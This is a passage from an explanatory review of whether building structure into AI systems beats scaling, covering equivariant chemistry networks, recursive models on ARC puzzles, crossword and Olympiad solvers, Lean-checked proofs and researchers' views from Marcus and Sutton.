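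The four networks differ in more than their symmetry, but two further tests make symmetry a likely explanation. Adding more detailed rotating features to eSEN, with the rest of the design unchanged, steepened its curve. Penalising the unconstrained network whenever it broke the symmetry did not improve its exponent for compute. Augmentation did not close the gap either. When the researchers used only 1% of the data and passed through it 100 times, eSEN's lead over an unconstrained network trained on rotated copies kept growing. This differs from the result with falling objects, but the tasks and networks differ too much to say why.

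Other comparisons in chemistry have given conflicting results. *The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment on NequIP, an equivariant network from 2022, in which adding features that rotate with the input made error fall faster as training data grew, even though the number of weights stayed the same. NequIP also predicted forces in water and ice at least as accurately as an earlier model, using 133 training configurations instead of the earlier model's 133,500. But according to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), such gains often disappear when researchers control for the parameters that equivariance adds. It calls the choice between building equivariance in and learning it "still an ongoing debate".

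The best evidence for learning comes from Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They gave a plain transformer only the type and coordinates of each atom, with the molecule's charge and spin, and did not tell it which atoms were neighbours. The transformer had 1 billion parameters and used about the same training compute as a 6-million-parameter eSEN. It predicted energies slightly better, with an average error of 118 millielectronvolts against 130, but its errors on forces were 41% higher. It ran faster than the eSEN because chips and software suit transformers well.

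The transformer learned some of the physics. In its early layers, attention between atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of their distance, like an electrostatic force, and faded at about the range that chemists set by hand in other networks. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly. The researchers had trained the transformer on randomly rotated molecules, so people had supplied this symmetry through the examples, although the researchers present it as learned from data alone. The way attention changed with distance is better evidence of learning from data alone, because nothing in the training procedure pointed to it.

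These results do not settle whether the transformer would overtake eSEN at a larger scale. Kreiman and colleagues compared the two at only one budget, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because larger ones trained unstably. Meanwhile, equivariant models are coming to need less compute. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, report that their own equivariant models are among the fastest available and can learn from very large data sets with much less compute than before.

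### Designs based on the brain

Rotational symmetry is a fact about the world, not about how people think, which is the subject of Standing Question 12. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, released in June 2025 by the Singapore laboratory Sapient, is closer to that subject. Wang and colleagues (2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*) based it on the brain's use of several levels that work at different speeds. One module plans slowly while another works out details quickly. With only 27 million parameters, the model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

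ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%. ARC Prize then ran an ablation study, which removes or replaces one part of a system at a time. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size left the score within about 5 points of the original. Nobody had tuned the replacement, and the original used more computation, so even that difference may not be due to the hierarchy.

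Most of the gain came from other parts of the model, which feeds its answer back into itself and revises it. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Revision helped mainly during training. A model trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass during the test.

The model's performance also depended on its training data. Wang and colleagues described it as learning from 1,000 examples, but they also trained it on as many as 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of each puzzle. According to ARC Prize, about 300 versions would have been enough. To make them, a person had to know that such changes leave the puzzle's underlying rule intact. The model also trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on their answers. It scored 31% when trained on these examples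 alone. It recognised each puzzle by a label, so it could not attempt one it had not trained on.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then dropped the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model applies one network of 7 million parameters repeatedly to improve its answer, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This simpler model outscored the one based on the brain and had about a quarter as many parameters. Training it still took more than 48 hours on four H100 chips, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). Like its predecessor, it depended on labels, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that it solved nothing when given the wrong one. The same paper found that a vote among the model's answers to altered versions of a puzzle added almost 11 points.

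The model could do without the part of its design that came specifically from a theory of the brain. A supporter of building in how we think could still claim the loop as a success, since people revise their answers too. But repeated revision is also one of the most general ways to turn extra computation into better answers, and many numerical methods use it without any reference to the mind.

### Learning language from little data

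Children learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, so language is a natural place to look for useful human biases. Some cognitive scientists explain this fast learning with Bayesian models, which start with a prior, a built-in assumption about which grammars are more likely. Such a model can learn an artificial language from a few sentences, but it is too slow for ordinary English, and its grammars are too rigid.

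McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, transferred a prior of this kind to a neural network. They drew many artificial languages from the prior, favouring simple ones, and trained the network on them one at a time. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next one faster. The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from few examples, much as the Bayesian model did. It could also learn from a corpus of real English, where it handled recursion (phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind) better than a network that had not been trained on the artificial languages.

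This is a way to lower *B* in the scaling law without necessarily raising *E*. The prior affects only where learning starts, so enough data can override it if it is wrong. TabPFN gets its prior for tables in a similar way.

But the practice may not have taught the network what its designers intended. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms Rather Than Bayesian Priors*, found that networks trained this way had acquired useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple languages. Practice on one well-chosen language could help as much as practice on 5,000. The theory behind the method did not explain why it worked, as was also the case with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

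### From small models to the largest

The most direct recent test on language models is *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 6,000 small transformers. The researchers changed only the activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. They first trained two curves to suit one kind of text, such as web pages, Python code or school mathematics. Then they froze the curves and used them in new models trained from scratch. Each curve had 64 adjustable points, so only 128 numbers carried over to the new models.

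Curves tuned to a data set outperformed the standard transformer on all seven data sets. Those tuned to ordinary language also did well on code and no worse than the standard curves on mathematics, but those tuned to mathematics did worse on language and code. Tuning helped most on narrow tasks. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points in models trained on many types of mathematical question, and by 3.5 to 7.5 points in models trained on a single type. Curves tuned to text in scrambled order worked very poorly, so the benefit depended on the structure of the text, not just on word frequency.

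This supports the panel's view that different designs suit different jobs. It supports hand-coding less strongly, because an automatic procedure found the curves, and Sutton could call that procedure a meta-method. The procedure also trained 20 models at once to tune each pair of curves, and the comparison with the standard transformer leaves out that compute.

Teney and colleagues call it "a key open question" whether the benefit would survive in a large model. It persisted when they tripled the number of layers and used more data, but their models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. They chose small models partly because large models and large data sets can hide differences between designs. Small experiments are therefore good for detecting the effect of structure, but they are poor evidence of whether it matters in a large model.

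The gap in computation is wider still. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much computation as the largest run in the experiment on falling objects, and about 6 million times as much as the billion-parameter chemistry transformer. A trend fitted to small runs can change over so large a gap. *E* is also hard to estimate from small runs, because the part of the error that more data would remove still obscures it. Small runs also don't measure abilities that appear only in larger models.

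More computing power alone would not settle whether built-in structure helps language models. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, finds no measurements like those of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh for models that work through language. In chemistry the relevant symmetry is unambiguous, so researchers know what to build into one network and leave out of the other. Nobody has an equally certain account of the structure of language or human reasoning, so a large experiment that found no benefit from one proposed structure would leave the others untested.

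## Working systems: hybrids, general models and how experts read the record

No one has run controlled experiments at the scale of the largest language models, so the evidence at that scale comes mostly from contests. Crosswords and the International Mathematical Olympiad are informative because both hybrids and general models have attempted them and the scoring is strict, although many things change at once in contests, as in the field's history.

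### Crosswords

The AI100 panel illustrated its "winning recipe" with Dr. Fill, a program that Matt Ginsberg had been entering in the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament since 2012. On its own, it never finished above 11th. For 2021, Ginsberg joined a group at Berkeley. *Automated Crossword Solving* (Wallace, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that their combined entry scored 12,825 points, while the best of the 1,033 human competitors scored 12,810.

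Berkeley supplied the learned part of the program, two neural networks trained on millions of old clues and answers. The networks turned clues and possible answers into lists of numbers, and the program ranked each answer by how well its numbers matched the clue's. Ginsberg supplied a classical search that first followed this ranking, then tried grids that departed from it in only a few places. He had also written code for crossword conventions, such as themes that put several letters in one square.

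None of this imitated human solvers. In Science Friday's *This Computer Won The 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament*, Ginsberg explained that Dr. Fill does not solve a puzzle "like we do". It missed one puzzle's theme completely but still made only one mistake in that puzzle. The panel's example therefore supports hand-written methods, but only weakly supports building in how people think.

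Dr. Fill won on speed. Competitors receive 10 points for each correct word, 150 for a perfect puzzle and 25 for each full minute left, less 25 for each wrong letter. AIhub's *The Berkeley Crossword Solver* (2022) reports that the program got three letters wrong across two puzzles. It would have lost up to 435 points for those errors: 300 in bonuses, 75 in time and 60 for six wrong words. A person who scored 12,810 without a mistake would have been about 18 minutes slower than the program over the seven puzzles. The tournament's director, Will Shortz, lists 119 people who made no mistakes. Tyler Hinman, one of the human finalists, won the playoff and the prize.

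Wallace and colleagues later tested the components on *New York Times* puzzles from 2021.

| Clue answering | Grid filling | Puzzles solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Fill | Dr. Fill | 70.5% |
| Berkeley networks | Dr. Fill | 73.7% |
| Berkeley networks | Belief propagation | 44.3% |
| Berkeley networks | Belief propagation, then learned corrections | 81.7% |

Belief propagation passes probabilities back and forth between clues and squares until they settle. Michael Littman, the panel's chair, used it in his crossword solver, Proverb, in the 1990s. In the last row, the program also tries changing one or two letters at a time, and another neural network scores the results. Better clue answering alone added only about three points, and most of the later gain came from combining search with learned scoring. Berkeley left out the code for themes. Its solver still did better overall, but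 themed puzzles made up 21 of the 43 it failed to solve perfectly.

General language models were slower to catch up. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo answered 41% of *New York Times* clues correctly and often gave answers of the wrong length. With a hand-written search that kept only answers whose crossing letters matched, it reached 93% accuracy on Monday puzzles, the easiest of the week, and solved 48% of them perfectly. In *CrossWordBench*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models whole grids without such a search, and the best model got about 49% of the words right in the larger grids. Models trained to reason at length were much better at making crossing words agree.

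British-style cryptic crosswords are harder for machines. Each clue hides a definition and wordplay inside a misleading phrase, and many letters belong to only one word, so crossing words expose fewer errors. The answer to "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece?" is SNARF, meaning to eat greedily ("wolf"), because removing the bottom bar of the E in SNARE ("trap") leaves an F. Three of the five human finalists at the *Times* Crossword Championship in October 2026 failed to solve that clue, according to PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026).

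The program Darmok solved all seven championship puzzles without a mistake and finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, more than three minutes ahead of the human champion. In *Darmok*, Chatterjee (2026) describes how he built it. Three language models answer each clue separately. A hand-written program keeps the answers that fit together and sends the other clues back with the letters found so far. A fourth model attempts the whole puzzle in the background, and a dictionary search fills any gaps.

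Chatterjee then gave the same seven puzzles to GPT-6 Astra, the background model, three times each, with a single prompt per puzzle. It solved them perfectly in all 21 attempts, taking a median of 4 minutes 32 seconds. The puzzles were newer than its training data, so it could not have memorised them. Chatterjee asked whether he had built a Rube Goldberg machine, an overly elaborate device for a simple job. On a separate set of 463 clues, removing his system's repeated attempts with known letters reduced its correct answers by 13, but removing any other single stage reduced them by at most one.

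He defends the design on grounds of reliability. During the final, one provider's service slowed so much that the other models had to supply 17 of the 30 answers. GPT-6 Astra was also slower than the full system in most runs on a harder type of cryptic crossword with obscure vocabulary. But adding backup models doesn't build in any knowledge of crosswords, and an engineer would add them to any service that sometimes fails. The repeated attempts are better evidence for built-in structure, although they encode only the rule that crossing words share a letter.

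Only three months earlier, Hawking (2026) had reported in *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find* that people "eat the machines for breakfast" at cryptics. The choice of model may explain much of the difference. In Chatterjee's single-prompt tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in the spring, solved 7 of 21 perfectly. The panel's recipe kept winning tournaments, as the panel had predicted, but by late 2026 a general model could do without most of it on a standard championship puzzle.

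### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that both systems depended on hand-written symbolic programs.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. Its developers first had a language model translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. A second network then proposed proof steps, a search explored combinations of them, and Lean rejected any that were invalid. The network trained on each complete proof, so it could improve without human proofs of the problems. AlphaProof kept training during the contest by generating variations of the contest problems and learning from those it solved.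 It solved three of the contest problems, including one that only five contestants solved.

AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry, combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from a diagram, but many problems need an extra point or line that is not in the diagram. The language model proposes one, the engine tries again, and the two alternate until the engine reaches the conclusion. For the 2024 problem, the model proposed a point that formed a right angle with two existing points. This created the similar triangles the engine needed, and the system finished in 19 seconds. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of the Olympiad geometry problems of the past 25 years, up from 54% for the first AlphaGeometry.

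The learned half of the first AlphaGeometry proved replaceable. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a system with no neural network that added points at random. It solved 25 of 30 older problems, one more than the first AlphaGeometry, and better hand-written rules for choosing points raised it to gold-medal standard. This is among the best results for built-in structure since 2021, but it comes from a narrow field where a short list of rules covers most of what a solver needs.

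A year later Google DeepMind entered a version of its general model, Gemini Deep Think, which used no symbolic engine or other outside tool, according to The Decoder. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Score | 28 of 42, silver | 35 of 42, gold |
| Problem statements | Experts translated them into formal languages | Official wording |
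| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the contest's limits |
| Proofs | Formal | Ordinary mathematical prose |

Other things changed besides the symbolic parts. Google DeepMind (2025) had trained Gemini further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, let it explore several solutions in parallel before answering, and given it a selection of well-written solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. The underlying model was also a year newer, and the problems were different. We therefore can't tell from the two contests how much the symbolic parts had helped or hindered. The results do show that a general model could beat the hybrid's score without using symbolic parts during the contest or having an expert translate the problems.

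In July 2026 AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV. The 2025 result is more useful for Standing Question 12 because a perfect score alone does not show whether a system used symbolic tools.

### What a proof checker adds

Lean returned to prominence four months later. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared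 on 25 November.

A proof checker makes proofs of such length practical. If a system makes one undetected mistake in every million lines, the chance that a proof of *n* lines contains none is about *e*^(−*n*/1,000,000), which is 93% for 76,000 lines but about one in 24 million for 17 million lines. No person could read the longer proof closely enough to find the mistakes, but Lean can find them because a small program at its core tests each step against fixed rules. Mathematicians have to trust only that program and the statement of the theorem, which they still have to check themselves because Lean can't check whether the formal version means what they intended.

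Lean, the proof checker, can reject invalid steps, but a valid step may still lead nowhere, so something else has to choose which steps to try. If ten steps look reasonable at every point, there are 10²⁰ ways to write a 20-step proof. In AlphaProof, a trained network made these choices. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported. Checking can help the search indirectly by identifying which attempts are worth learning from, as it did for AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents Lean as an environment for this learning.

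Lean fits the "external tools" meaning of "building in", one of the four. People put a great deal of work into writing its rules and the library of definitions that formal proofs draw on. But the rules specify which steps are valid, without describing how mathematicians come up with them. This also explains why the Olympiad and Riemann results are compatible. A human can grade a contest proof of a few pages, so a checker adds little once the model is good enough, but it becomes much more valuable as proofs grow too long for people to read.

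### Who can claim these systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, counts many current systems as successes for the symbolic side. AI100 cited a 2020 paper of his when it suggested that combined methods might make the best progress. In a July 2025 post, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus pointed out that leading language models did better on hard tests when they could write and run computer code. The program that runs the code applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, so he considers the combination neurosymbolic. He makes a similar argument about coding agents in later posts.

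By the usual definition he is right, and his point counters the claim that neural networks alone produced every recent success. But that definition is so broad that it includes a model with a calculator, and it would have made the panel's forecast about neurosymbolic AI almost certain to come true. Python, the language these models most often use, is also not the kind of specialised component the panel had in mind. It was already 30 years old in 2021 and contains no theory of any subject the models were tested on.

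The opposing reading is that the models learned to use general tools, much as people do. This reading depends on who supplies the method. Ginsberg wrote the search in Dr. Fill. When a language model solves a problem with Python, it writes the program and controls when it runs, so training supplies the part that Sutton warned against building in. This reading seems to describe models that write their own code better. It fits AlphaGeometry 2 poorly, because the system's designers wrote the geometric rules and fixed how its two halves would take turns. Darmok is also closer to Marcus's side, even if its symbolic stages mattered less than Chatterjee had expected.

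A fairer test of both readings would follow the same tool across successive models. If the tool's advantage shrinks, it was making up for a weakness that training later removed, as Sutton would predict. Crosswords and Olympiad problems look like examples. If the advantage holds or grows, the tool does something that learning does not replace. Very long proofs are the best candidate for this so far.

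Sutton thinks language models only partly support his view. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview about Oak Lab, the company the two men had founded, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson. They improved enormously with computation, but he thinks the finite supply of human text will eventually hold them back. He also objected that their weights do not change after release, so they stop learning when people start using them.

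Javed, Sutton's former student, added that synthetic data would still depend on people, because someone has to decide which data are good. Brooks had made much the same point against Sutton in 2019. Sutton's side now uses it against language models, which suggests that the two men were closer on this than their posts implied. A 2026 Econlib article similarly argued that people now use their insight to steer systems that scale, rather than to encode intelligence. One reader replied that a call for better learning algorithms does not contradict the Bitter Lesson.

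AlphaProof is hard to assign to one side. Marcus can cite its use of Lean, but it also learned from proofs it had found for itself, which is close to what Sutton recommends. Sutton said that games and mathematics differ from the rest of the world because designers already know what each move or step leads to, so a system can plan ahead. It is harder for a system to learn a model of what actions lead to in the world and then plan with it, and he said that nobody had yet done this.

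His doubts about human text have not held up well in mathematics so far. Javed said in the same interview that current systems completely lack the ability to form new abstractions and use them to discover new knowledge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with such a strong claim, although Alpöge's guidance makes it hard to say how much of the discovery was Claude's. Every step of a mathematical proof can also be checked, so it is only weak evidence about Sutton's main examples, such as a robot whose motors wear out or an assistant that has to learn what one person wants. Sutton and Javed also have a company that depends on language models falling short.

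### What researchers expected

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies. About 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

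The result is good evidence that scepticism about scaling was common at the time, at least among the researchers who chose to answer, but it gives little support to hand-built components. Marcus could have answered "very unlikely" because he thinks models need symbols, Sutton because he thinks they need to keep learning from experience, and someone else because they expected a better general-purpose network.

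The wording is also dated. The respondents answered before general models won gold at the Olympiad, and it is unclear whether "current AI approaches" included long reasoning, training on problems with checkable answers, or tool use, all of which developers have since scaled. A respondent who meant only larger networks and more text could still think the answer correct, but one who meant everything in use by 2025 would have more reason to reconsider. Neither gold medals nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis amounts to human-level general intelligence, so the forecast remains open.
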